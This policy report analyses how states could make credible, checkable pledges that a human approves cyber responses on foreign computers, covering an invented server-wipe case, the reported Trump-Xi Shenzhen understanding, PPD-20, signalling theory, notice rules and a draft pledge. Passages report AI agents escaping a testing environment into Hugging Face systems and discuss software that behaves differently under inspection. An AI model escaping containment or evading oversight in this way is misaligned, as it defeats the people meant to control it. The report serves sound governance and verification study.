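# Making state pledges of human approval for external cyber responses credible and checkable

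## What would a state be promising?

An external response is a technical action that a state takes on computers outside its own networks to stop, trace or answer a cyberattack. Police forces, intelligence agencies and military commands carry out such actions. Software can now do much of the work, from finding the attacking machine to shutting it down, without a person operating it. Some governments say that a person will still approve external responses before they take effect, and others face calls to say so. In this report, the pledge means that promise, whether a state makes it publicly or privately to another government. The pledge contains several assertions, and the governments and citizens who might rely on it want different things from it.

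### External responses and the case for speed

The mildest external responses redirect traffic. A botnet is a large set of infected computers that take orders from a few command servers. Authorities can take over those servers and make the infected computers report to a government machine instead, which engineers call sinkholing. Other responses change something on the infected computers themselves. *Active Cyber Defense Operations* (Herpig 2021), a think-tank study of government-led measures, describes how authorities from eight countries did both to the Emotet botnet in January 2021. They gained control of its infrastructure, quarantined the malware on victims' machines, and changed its settings so that those machines contacted a system built to collect evidence. In the most intrusive response Herpig lists, a government exploits a flaw in the attackers' own computers and plants malware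 there to watch or disable them.

Herpig uses a similar term, active cyber defence, which includes orders to a country's own internet providers to block malicious traffic but excludes retaliation. External response excludes those orders and includes retaliation, because a state that strikes back at someone's computers faces the same question about who approved the action.

Defenders want software to do this work because attackers already use it. On 30 November 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an alert about programs that use large language models to automate stages of an attack. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that CISA had responded to numerous such incidents and judged that the tools make attackers faster and let them hit more organisations without changing their tactics. The article also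 quotes John Harmon of the security company Elastic, whose research found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. Harmon concludes that defenders cannot rely only on processes that run at human speed. Elastic sells defensive software, so he has an interest in that conclusion, though he also wants people to keep making the critical decisions.

Eight minutes is little time to wake an official and explain a technical problem, but most of what a defender needs to do in that time happens on its own network, such as cutting a connection or locking a stolen account. These are not external responses, and CISA's recommendations also concern organisations' own systems. The argument for external responses at machine speed has to rest on narrower cases, where one hostile server may be attacking many victims at once or where disconnecting may itself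 do the damage. In a strategy document covered by Arutz Sheva's *ראש מערך הסייבר מזהיר מהבינה המלאכותית*, Yossi Karadi, who heads Israel's National Cyber Directorate, gives an example of the second case, in which a defence system has seconds to decide whether to isolate a piece of infrastructure and a mistake could shut down an electricity network or a hospital.

### The wipe in State C

An invented case will make the pledge easier to analyse. Intruders have entered the network that controls the substations of State A's power company. Their commands arrive from two servers that a hosting firm in State C rents out by the month. The intruders are in State B, but nobody in A knows that yet. A's national defence system traces the commands to the two servers and proposes to break into them and wipe their disks. Neither the hosting firm nor C's government knows about the intrusion or the proposed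 response, and the firm's other customers may keep data on the same servers.

A wipe would stop these commands but also destroy evidence that could lead A to B. Herpig accepts that loss in principle, because he puts neutralising an attack ahead of attributing it (working out who carried it out) unless the defence depends on knowing. So whoever approves the wipe may properly do so without any idea that B is involved.

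Real attacks can look much like this one. In October 2026 attackers got into refrigeration controllers at roughly 700 retail sites in France and changed their defrost settings, and the French cybersecurity agency reported fires in at least 15 cases. French authorities only later attributed the attack to a unit affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to JNS's *Israel's next cyber test*. An official choosing a response on the first night might have known which machines to disable but not whose they were.

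### Four grades of human involvement

A person can have a hand in the wipe to very different degrees.

| Grade | What the person decides | The wipe in State C |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case approval | Whether this response, on these machines, goes ahead | A duty officer sees the two servers and the proposed wipe, and says yes or no |
| Pre-authorisation | Whether software may carry out a whole class of responses without asking again | Months earlier, a minister allowed the system to wipe any foreign server that sends commands to a substation |
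| Supervision with a veto | Whether to stop a response that software will otherwise carry out | The screen shows a one-minute countdown, and the wipe proceeds unless the officer cancels it |
| None | Nothing | The system wipes the servers, and staff learn of it from the log |

Human approval here means an authorised person's decision, made before the effect occurs, to let a particular external response go ahead. Only the top row of the table meets that definition. The minister in the second row made a decision in advance, but she never considered these two servers or C. In the third row, an officer has stepped out of the room, and his absence is treated as approval of the wipe.

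The word "particular" needs a test, because a single decision can cover many machines. The test is whether a person or a program made the final choice of targets. In 2021 the FBI asked for a warrant to delete web shells, small programs that intruders had left behind to keep remote access, from the servers of companies that had failed to remove them. Hundreds of vulnerable computers in the United States were still unpatched at the time. If a judge approves action on a known list of servers, that is approval of a particular response, however long the list. If software may add servers to the list afterwards, the judge's decision is a pre-authorisation.

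A state could reasonably use different grades of approval for different actions, such as pre-authorisation for sinkholing a botnet and case-by-case approval for a wipe. Karadi's document proposes a similar scheme, which divides the actions of AI systems into those a state may delegate fully, those it may allow within preset limits, those that require human approval, and irreversible actions of national consequence that no autonomous system may take. Herpig is stricter about the decision to launch, which he thinks governments must always make case by case, although his criteria allow an operation to run automatically once launched. If a pledge does not say which actions it covers, a listener cannot tell which of these schemes it follows.

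### How autonomous cyber agents are now

Software that can act alone may still be required to wait for human approval. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers on AI agents, which are language models that plan, use tools and act on the results. It sorts systems into four levels, from those that only make recommendations to those that act end to end with little or no human intervention. It also found that offensive agents are more autonomous than defensive ones, whose designers often require human approval. The survey defines the levels by the authority designers give a system, so two systems at opposite ends of the scale may run on the same model. Evidence of what a state's software can do therefore does not show which level of human involvement the state applies to it.

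The newest first-hand result on capability is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Zero Energy is AISI's simulation of a well-defended company network with no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models received an objective, worked out the method themselves and took control of the network without human help. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

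AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was defending the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a router error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found a meaningful risk to real-world systems but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The models' autonomy against real defenders is therefore less certain than the perfect scores suggest. Still, Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google had, for the first time, identified criminals who fully automate both the discovery and the exploitation of software flaws.

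Autonomous agents can also be slow. Help Net Security reports that the median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. If an agent needs most of a day to get into a network, somebody has plenty of time to approve the final step. The time pressure is real for quick, prepared actions against weakly protected machines, which could well include two rented servers, but a simple script can carry out those actions without an advanced model.

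The new agents do change what a person approves. OpenAI reserves its "Critical" cyber level for models that can, among other things, devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. If a duty officer in State A approves the goal "stop the attack on the substations" and an agent then chooses to wipe servers in C, the officer has approved the goal but not the external response.

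Armed forces are gradually moving in this direction. The US Army's cyber command is building a workforce of AI agents to run, defend or attack networks, and its commander said in October 2026 that people still check all of their work. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) adds that the command intends to give the agents more autonomy as they prove themselves. A state's pledge about today's practice may therefore describe an arrangement that the state plans to relax.

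### Four claims inside the pledge

Suppose A wipes the servers and then announces that a human approved it. An outsider would need to be convinced of four things before believing A.

The state would be promising that a person approved the wipe and could have refused it. Having a person on duty or having the system notify someone would not be enough.

State A would be promising that a human approved the action before it took effect. If the disks went blank at 02:14 and the officer signed at 02:20, the officer ratified an automatic action. The records of prior approval and later ratification can look identical except for the times, and A controls the clock that records them.

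The person had the authority to approve and adequate information to do it. Approval is a safeguard only if both are true. A minister who saw only a warning is no better a safeguard than a well-informed engineer with no legal power to act. Authority can be in doubt even in a celebrated operation. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office led the part of the Emotet takedown that disabled the malware, and Herpig reports that some legal scholars think this may have been illegal because the law does not permit that agency to conduct such operations. To have adequate information, the officer in A would need to know at least what the servers were doing and who else used them. It is harder to tell how much thought went into a recorded approval.

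A would also be promising that no response went out by another route. It could prove the other points with evidence about one night and one officer, but this one concerns everything that A's agencies, contractors and machines did. A's intelligence service may have its own system, and so may a private firm. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* describes a US presidential memorandum of 12 August 2026 that set up a programme in which vetted companies may conduct operations that disrupt or destroy foreign information systems, under federal authorisation and oversight. Federal authorisation may well involve a person's decision, but a promise of human approval that covered only the military would not cover these companies' operations. Software can also act where nobody meant it to. Khaama Press reports that in July 2026 experimental OpenAI agents escaped their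 testing environment and got into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI development platform. A state that ran such agents could honestly report that a person had approved every response it knew of, even if the agents had carried out others without its knowledge.

### Who is listening

State B, the adversary, mainly needs to tell a decision from a malfunction, and to do so within hours, while it is considering its reply. If A's software wipes servers on its own and B reads the act as deliberate, B may respond to a choice nobody made. A has a reason to be vague, since an enemy who learns how long approval takes can plan an attack that finishes sooner. Bogaciov (2026), in *Going on the offensive*, written for the industry coalition Cybersecurity Tech Accord, warns that as more governments adopt offensive strategies, they risk fuelling escalation and weakening trust. A pledge would have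 to work in those conditions.

State C has a different grievance, because it attacked no one and a foreign government has destroyed data on its territory. C will care about what the officer knew, above all whether anyone in A considered the hosting firm's other customers, and about whether the operation came from A's government. Roussey (2026), in *A French Perspective on the Trump Administration's New Plan for Cyber Operations*, argues that from France's perspective it is unacceptable to let private actors conduct "hack-backs", intrusions into an attacker's systems in return for an attack. Proof that an official in A approved the wipe would not resolve C's grievance, because A's approval does not replace C's consent, which the pledge does not cover.

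A's response may affect allies' networks or disrupt their investigations. In a joint operation like the one against Emotet, allies also need to know which state's official approves each step, and whether a partner's pledge covers actions the partner takes on their behalf. They can often learn this in confidence, so they are the easiest foreign audience to satisfy.

A's own public needs somebody to hold responsible. For that purpose, it may be enough that a court or parliamentary committee can find out who approved the response and under what law, even if citizens never see the details. Such evidence may mean little to B, which has no particular reason to trust A's judges.

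### Credible and checkable

A pledge is credible when others have reason to believe it because the state would lose something by breaking or faking it. It is checkable when someone outside the chain of command can obtain evidence that the state kept or broke it. A pledge can have either quality without the other. Suppose A's prime minister tells parliament that she will resign if any wipe goes out without a minister's approval. B may believe her somewhat more because she has put her job at stake, but it has nothing to inspect. Suppose instead that she says nothing in public, but a judge in A may read every approval record, the stored entry that shows who approved which response, when and on what information. One person can then check the pledge, but B may be no more inclined to believe it.

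The two properties support each other. The prime minister risks little by promising to resign if nobody could ever discover an unapproved wipe, so a better chance of discovery makes the same promise more credible. But discovery depends on what the checker can see. The judge could establish that an officer approved the wipe in C, and could compare the recorded time with the time of the effect. The judge's records could not show whether anything went out by another route, because a response that bypassed approval would have left no entry in them.

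## What have states already said about human approval?

The closest thing to a pledge between rival powers dates from November 2026, and neither government has published a text of it. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific leaders. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC what they had agreed.

### The Shenzhen meeting

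Bessent described the agreement between Trump and Xi in three ways in one interview, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the Trump administration's name for AI, which is short for "super intelligence". He also said SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

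These are different promises. Bessent's opening formula covers every military decision but requires only that someone be involved, and an officer watching a countdown is arguably involved. The ban on autonomy comes closer to requiring approval, but only for major actions. The last formula also uses the word "major" and applies only to the launch of an operation.

None of them mentions cyber operations. Cyberattacks came up in the interview as a danger posed by Chinese models and a reason for American laboratories to stay ahead. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained what counts as major or how anyone would monitor compliance. A cyberattack that blacked out a city would surely count as major. Wiping two rented servers in State C probably would not, and if a civilian agency did it, it would not be a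 military action.

The threshold matters because escalation could start well below it. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* describes a scenario from Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity and the other country retaliates before it understands what happened. Neither country launches a major military operation before that retaliation.

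In the Chinese account of Shenzhen, Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relays the state news agency Xinhua. This is Xi's proposal, not an agreement between the two men, and it does not refer to military decisions. It is broader than Bessent's version because it covers all AI, but a government could claim to control software that it allows to act alone. Xi had also used the phrase two months earlier, judging by the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’: Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026), so its return in November is weak evidence that China accepted anything new.

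No White House text confirms the agreement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) covers Xi's September visit to Washington, so it cannot record what the two men said in November. Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" at a press conference, but the White House had not answered Frudd (2026) about the agreement when *Bessent* was published.

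Bessent may still have reported the conversation accurately. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes him as the lead American official on relations with China, and he helped create the two countries' dialogue on AI threats, which is separate from any promise about approval. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) dates the presidents' agreement on such a channel to September. Outsiders have only one well-placed official's spoken summary, which the other side has not repeated.

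### Earlier statements

The public has seen one detailed set of American rules on who approves a cyber response, and it was leaked. Barack Obama signed the top-secret Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20) in October 2012. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, gave it to the press, and *The Guardian* published it in June 2013.

Under PPD-20, the president had to specifically approve any defensive or offensive operation that an agency head thought reasonably likely to have "significant consequences". These included loss of life, serious damage to property, retaliation against the United States and serious harm to its foreign policy or economy. American agencies also had to get consent from countries where they expected effects, unless the president had approved a military action without it or the United States was acting in self-defence.

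Obama made an exception for emergencies. If there was no time to reach the president, the defence secretary or another authorised agency head could order a defensive operation against an imminent threat or a continuing attack. The official had to conclude that the action was necessary to prevent loss of life or lasting damage to vital functions such as critical infrastructure, and that ordinary network defence would not work in time. The action had to be limited, non-lethal and unlikely to have significant consequences, and the president had to be informed as soon as feasible.

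If State A followed these rules, an attack on substations might well justify an agency head approving the wipe in C as an emergency action. But if that official expected a serious quarrel with C, the president would have to decide. Obama's directive assigned the decision to an office according to the expected harm. It did not address whether software could choose the servers once an office had approved the operation.

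In August 2018 Trump replaced PPD-20 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, whose text remains secret. His national security adviser, John Bolton, said the following month that "our hands are not tied as they were in the Obama administration". By most accounts the new memorandum let the Pentagon approve more operations without seeking agreement from other agencies. Congress had to pass a law in 2019 to obtain copies of such memoranda. The Biden administration reportedly revised the process in 2022 without publishing the rules. The August 2026 memorandum on private companies opened another route for operations abroad.

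The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, first issued a month after PPD-20, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it excludes autonomous cyberspace systems. The Pentagon kept that exclusion when it revised the directive in January 2023. American statements about human judgement over weapons are therefore not promises about cyber responses.

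Britain has described its practice more openly. In April 2023 the National Cyber Force, a partnership of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence, published *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice*. The paper commits the force to being accountable, precise and calibrated, and refers to ministerial approval, legal authorisation and parliamentary scrutiny. It does not promise that a minister will consider each operation separately, and British statute allows ministers to authorise some acts abroad by description. The force also argues that an operation can have more effect if the adversary is unsure whether it took place. A government that holds that view will seldom confirm a particular operation, let alone that it was approved.

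The widest multilateral text is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November. By late 2024 more than fifty states had endorsed it, but China had not. Endorsing states agree that military AI should operate within "a responsible human chain of command and control", that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses, and that states should be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. These commitments could apply to a military cyber agent, but a commander who pre-authorises a class of wipes can satisfy all of them. The declaration is not legally binding and does not cover intelligence agencies or police forces acting outside the military.

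The November version dropped a sentence from the February version that called for human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. A year later, in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed a similar principle, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Unlike the Shenzhen agreement, this principle appeared in both governments' published accounts. It covers only the use of nuclear weapons and does not apply to an ordinary external response.

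### How words gain credibility

James Fearon, a political scientist, set out the standard account of why one government might believe another. A promise that a government can make and break without consequence carries little information, because a government that doesn't mean it can make it too. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes two ways to add a cost. Leaders tie their hands when they create a penalty they will face later if they don't follow through, typically from their own public. They sink costs when they bear the cost at the outset, for example by mobilising troops.

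In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs, because bluffing would not benefit them. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war than sinking costs does. Fearon found it puzzling that real governments do not always follow this logic.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has applied the distinction to AI, counting public policy statements and votes in international bodies as tying hands, and licensing requirements as sunk costs. By that standard, every published statement on human approval ties some government's hands a little. The strength of the commitment depends on whether anyone could notice a breach and penalise the government for it.

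| Statement | What a breach would cost | What making it cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPD-20, 2012 | Trouble inside the government, which had promised outsiders nothing | Nothing as a signal, since Obama kept it secret |
| US memorandum, 2018 | Outsiders cannot tell, because they do not know the rules | Nothing visible |
| UK paper, 2023 | Embarrassment in parliament if a breach came out | Some loss of secrecy |
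| Political Declaration, 2023 | Some standing among endorsing states, if they could agree that a breach had occurred | Officials' time, and some reporting on implementation |
| US-China nuclear principle, 2024 | A great deal, if either state were found to have handed the decision to a machine | Little, because the United States already had such a policy |
| Shenzhen, 2026 | Little, because the two accounts share no text | Nothing visible |

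PPD-20 scores badly as a signal, but it is the best evidence in the table of a government's internal rules. Obama's officials wrote it to instruct their own agencies, so they had no reason to make the United States look good. It shows what the rules were between 2012 and 2018 but not whether agencies followed them, and Trump could cancel it without breaking a promise to anybody.

The nuclear principle is more believable than the Shenzhen agreement, even though both come from meetings of presidents. Both governments use the same wording for the principle, its subject is narrow, and keeping it demands little that either leader would want to refuse. A promise that asks so little is easy to believe, but it is also little evidence that the leaders would show restraint elsewhere.

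Fearon's model concerns leaders who signal that they will act if challenged, while the pledge is a promise not to act in a certain way. If a president promises to defend an ally and then doesn't, everybody sees it. If A's software wipes two servers without the promised approval, C sees the same effect as if a human had approved it, so a penalty such as the prime minister's offered resignation applies only if somebody discovers the breach. Tying hands in public therefore works less well for human approval than for a military guarantee.

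Sunk costs do not depend on discovery in the same way. A could staff an approval desk around the clock with officers who have the authority to refuse and lawyers to advise them. The expense would show that A takes approval seriously, provided that others could see the desk, but it would not stop A's software from bypassing the desk. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek adds two kinds of cost that fit this case somewhat better. Instalment costs continue after the promise, as the officers' salaries would. Reducible costs are paid at the outset, but the sender recovers part of them by following through, as A would if the desk also made its approved responses more accurate. In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms improved credibility when the costs were high, and reducible costs did so even when they were low. These experiments tested signalling in general, so they do not show how a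 rival intelligence service would interpret evidence such as a duty roster.

Governments may not want to bind themselves in order to be credible. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues from Cold War crises that states avoid tying their hands because they fear being dragged into the wrong war, and make flexible commitments instead. His cases concern threats of war, but his argument would explain why statements about AI keep using "major", "appropriate" and "involved", words that let a government change its practice without breaking its promise.

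Deterrence gives a state another reason to resist the pledge. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose work Reiter challenges, argued that a threat is most credible when the state making it has as little discretion as possible over carrying it out. The extreme case is a machine that retaliates by itself. A state that wants to deter intruders may therefore want them to believe that no official can hesitate. If A requires an officer's approval, B may hope that the officer will refuse. By making the pledge, A would give up that advantage in exchange for a lower risk that B will mistake a malfunction for an attack.

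### Notice before a countermeasure

International law already asks states to take a step that foreign governments can observe before some external responses. A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act that an injured state may take against the state that wronged it, to make that state stop. The rules are in the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Under article 52, the injured state must first call on the wrongdoer to meet its obligations, notify it of the decision to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate. It may skip the notification and the offer if it urgently needs to act to preserve its rights, but this exception does not mention the call to meet obligations.

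The Norwegian government's *Norwegian Positions on Selected Questions of International Law Relating to Cyberspace* (2021) applies these rules to cyber operations. Norway holds that the injured state should notify the responsible state of the violation, the grounds for attributing it and the intention to respond. It allows a state to act without notice if a warning might reveal sensitive methods or capabilities, or prevent the countermeasure from working. The exception for countermeasures that a warning would defeat resembles the urgency exception. The exception for sensitive methods is wider, because it applies even when the state has time to give notice, and nearly any intrusive cyber operation uses methods that the state would rather not reveal.

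Other governments disagree about how far the duty to give notice applies in cyberspace. In 2019, the Netherlands and France published positions that kept the general procedure but made an exception for urgent countermeasures. Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said in 2018 that his government did not accept a legal obligation to give prior notice in every case, since notice could expose highly sensitive capabilities. Roy Schöndorf, then Israel's deputy attorney general, said in 2020 that there was no absolute duty to notify. The Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, said the same year that states' views on notice differ because of the need for secrecy or urgency. A's failure to give notice before a response is therefore poor evidence that it broke the law, and even weaker evidence that no human approved the response.

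When notice does come, it is useful evidence. Suppose A has traced the intrusion to B and tells B's foreign ministry at noon that it will disrupt B's operation unless the attack stops by six. When the disruption comes that evening, B knows it was deliberate and not a malfunction. A also cannot easily disown the result, because it has already admitted responsibility. B still does not know whether a person chose the target machines, and software could have sent the message. A meeting between an ambassador and a minister would be harder to automate than an email, but it would take more time.

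The duty to give notice before taking countermeasures does not apply in the case where notice is most needed. Norway allows countermeasures only against the state responsible for the original wrong, and only when the injured state is confident of its attribution. On the night of the wipe, nobody in A knows that B is involved, and C has done nothing wrong. A would instead have to plead necessity, which excuses an otherwise unlawful act when it is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. Norway gives almost exactly this example, an operation to disrupt an attack that runs through infrastructure in a third country. A state pleading necessity need not know who is behind the attack, and necessity carries no duty of prior notice like the one in article 52.

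A could warn C anyway, and the warning would have legal effect. Norway holds that a state which knows of a seriously harmful cyber operation running through its territory must take the reasonable measures available to stop it. Once A has told C about the servers, C can no longer claim it didn't know. C might then persuade the hosting firm to disconnect the servers without wiping them, which would preserve the other customers' data and the evidence A needs. It is uncertain whether C could act before the intruders opened the breakers.

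### Proposed norms and a draft pledge

Researchers have suggested language that fits cyber operations better than the presidents' statements do. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, proposed in September 2026 that humans should keep sole authority to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks by the United States or China on the other's nuclear command and communications systems or strategically important infrastructure. The Jerusalem Post reports her proposal together with Jiang's, which would forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems autonomously and would protect energy, finance and healthcare.

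Both proposals classify operations by target instead of size. This is an improvement, because two governments can agree more easily on what counts as a hospital than on what counts as a major operation. However, Sisson's word "initiate" leaves a gap, since it could describe an officer who approves only a goal. Jiang also asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words for different levels of autonomy. The Shenzhen accounts show the need for one, since the governments did not even use the same words. Neither proposal, as reported, would protect the rented servers in C, which belong to no sensitive sector and to neither great power.

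Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Active Cyber Defense* (2023), a brief by Herpig, had already covered more of that ground with nine operational norms. Under these norms, a government should respond to malicious activity but not punish it, talk to allies before operating in their jurisdictions, and avoid uninvolved third parties. It should also place the main operating agency under strict frameworks and a central authority, assess impact, and be transparent. C could invoke these norms, but they mainly concern where and how a government acts, so a pledge on human approval has to add who decides, when, and about which machines.

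A draft that covers these points, written for State A, could read as follows.

> 1. This pledge covers every technical action that State A takes on computers outside its own networks to stop, trace or answer a cyberattack. It applies to A's armed forces, intelligence services and police, to companies acting with A's authority, and to actions of any size.
>
> 2. An official with the legal power to refuse an action will approve it before it takes effect. The approval will identify the target machines and the intended effect. Software will not add targets afterwards. Failure to cancel an action does not count as approval.
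>
> 3. Before deciding, the official will receive A's assessment of who else uses the machines, where they are and who is behind the attack, including any doubts.
>
> 4. Software may act under approval given in advance only for the types of action that A lists in a public annex. The annex will not include deleting data or disabling a machine.
>
> 5. If an action will delete data or disable a machine, A will tell the government of the country where the machine is. It will do so beforehand or, if a warning would defeat the action, within 24 hours afterwards. A need not reveal its methods.
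>
> 6. If A discovers that an action took place without the required approval, it will tell the affected government within 24 hours and compensate the owners of the machines for the damage.
>
> 7. A will give 90 days' public notice before it weakens or withdraws this pledge.

Clause 4 would let A sinkhole a botnet at machine speed without misleading anyone. The drawback for A is that an intruder who reads the annex would learn that A's software cannot wipe a server by itself. The 90-day period in clause 7 would prevent a repeat of 2018, when one secret memorandum replaced another and other governments had to infer the change from an adviser's remarks.

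Governments would probably argue most over clauses 5 and 6. Notifying C means admitting to an operation that might otherwise have gone unnoticed, and Britain and Israel have already declined to accept an absolute duty to give notice, even to a wrongdoer. Clause 6 is open to abuse because A could excuse a deliberate attack that went badly by saying "our software did it". Having to pay compensation would discourage this, but A might still think a large enough operation was worth the price.

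## Why can outsiders not simply inspect the system?

Suppose State A adopts the draft pledge, and State B answers that it will believe A once B's own engineers have examined the response system. Arms inspectors have counted missiles in other countries' silos for decades, but A would almost certainly refuse this request, and would have good reasons to do so even if it had kept every clause. If A did agree, B's engineers could study the software for a month and still not know whether a person would approve the next wipe.

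### What an inspection gives away

Rival states could save a lot of money by agreeing to limit their weapons, yet they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of cheating does not fully explain this, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting the other side inspect. But the other side then sees more than it needs to. Inspectors who confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how best to attack it.

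A deal therefore has to meet two conditions at once. The monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, and it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. The two political scientists express the condition on cheating as an inequality, which in simplified notation is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

In a given period, τ is the chance that the monitoring state notices cheating, and λ is the chance that the cheating succeeds, for instance by producing a working weapon. S is the deal's benefit, G is how much better a cheat does by succeeding than by getting caught, k is the cost of cheating, and δ discounts the future. The left-hand side is the expected penalty, which is the loss of the deal's benefits multiplied by the chance of detection, and the right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The inequality sets the lowest τ that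 will deter cheating, while the danger of exposure sets the highest τ that the monitored state can tolerate. If the lowest is above the highest, no deal is possible, however much both states would gain from one.

The term in square brackets reflects Coe and Vaynman's assumption that successful cheating becomes known, because everybody notices a new weapon. But C cannot tell an unapproved wipe from an approved one, so the bracket shrinks to τ and only monitoring can deter cheating. Cheating would, though, save A only the few minutes that an officer takes to decide. This is a small gain compared with a secret nuclear weapon, and in the model a smaller gain requires less monitoring.

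A state may also refuse inspection for reasons unrelated to guilt. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections of its weapons programmes. It had suspended those programmes by 1996, but it believed that Washington would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies still presumed that the programmes continued, because they expected a state so skilled at concealment to leave little evidence. If A turns B's engineers away, B learns very little about whether A keeps its pledge.

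Between the world wars, the great powers had most success in limiting large warships, which their spies could track without permission. Cyber tools are close to the opposite case. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later studied which technologies make the trade-off most severe, and Daley (2026) discusses their answer in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on AI and arms control. The severity depends on how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one, and on how widely the technology is used in the rest of the armed forces and the economy. Missile silos are easy to recognise and stay where they are. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, so inspectors who check fermenters will see a good deal of legitimate industry. Civilian nuclear plants can look like military ones, but they are isolated enough that states could admit inspectors without exposing much else. The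 trade-off is worst when a technology is present everywhere and its uses look alike, because inspectors need to see a great deal and each inspection exposes more of the host's other activities. Vaynman and Volpe put cyber weapons in that group.

A's response system has both properties in an extreme form. The command that erases an intruder's disk is the one an administrator uses to erase an old disk. The system also draws on the sensors, analysts and foreign footholds of A's intelligence service. An engineer who examines how the system chose the two servers in C will learn what A can see and which networks A has already entered.

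Cyber tools also lose their value once an adversary has seen them. A missile works as well after an inspection as before, but an intrusion tool usually depends on a flaw that the target's owner has not repaired, and anyone who has seen the tool can repair the flaw or exploit it. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a tool that most experts trace to the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had issued a repair the month before, reportedly after a warning from the agency. In May the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread to some 150 countries, infecting machines whose owners had not installed the repair.

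Less intrusive monitoring helps only in part, because the analysis that improves monitoring also improves spying, as Daley warns. Suppose A gave B only a monthly count of approved responses and the average approval time. B could estimate how often A acts abroad, notice when the number jumped, and work out how fast an attack must be to finish before A approves a response. Daley asks for "filterability", meaning that monitors can separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and the inspected state can check what they collected. He considers it conjecture that this would work against a hostile state, even for large data centres.

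The trade-off does not rule out every agreement. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) point out that states have sometimes managed to limit weapons despite such obstacles. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make agreements possible. Rivals that once relied on informal understandings may then sign lightly monitored agreements, and rivals that expected deception may gamble on intensive verification.

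### The same software with and without approval

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts developed detectors that distinguished the two by the neutrons their warheads emitted, but inspectors have no comparable measurement for AI systems, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

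Human approval is even harder to measure, because it may be only a setting. A's system might keep a list of response types that must wait for an officer, and an administrator could remove the officer from decisions about wiping by deleting "wipe" from the list. The American Patriot air defence system has had a similar setting for years. It can wait for an operator to order each launch, or it can run in an automatic mode and fire unless the operator stops it. An inspector who took a battery apart would find the same components in either mode.

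The copy that B's engineers examine may also differ from the one A uses. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a CSET brief, warns that an owner could change the software immediately after an inspection, so a clean result gives certainty only in the very short term. A dishonest owner could also use software that behaves differently during an inspection. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognise a laboratory emissions test and cut pollution only while the test ran. Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust from cars on the road. A's system could likewise wait for an officer's approval only when inspectors were present, but nobody could catch it by the same method, because outsiders would have nothing comparable to exhaust to measure.

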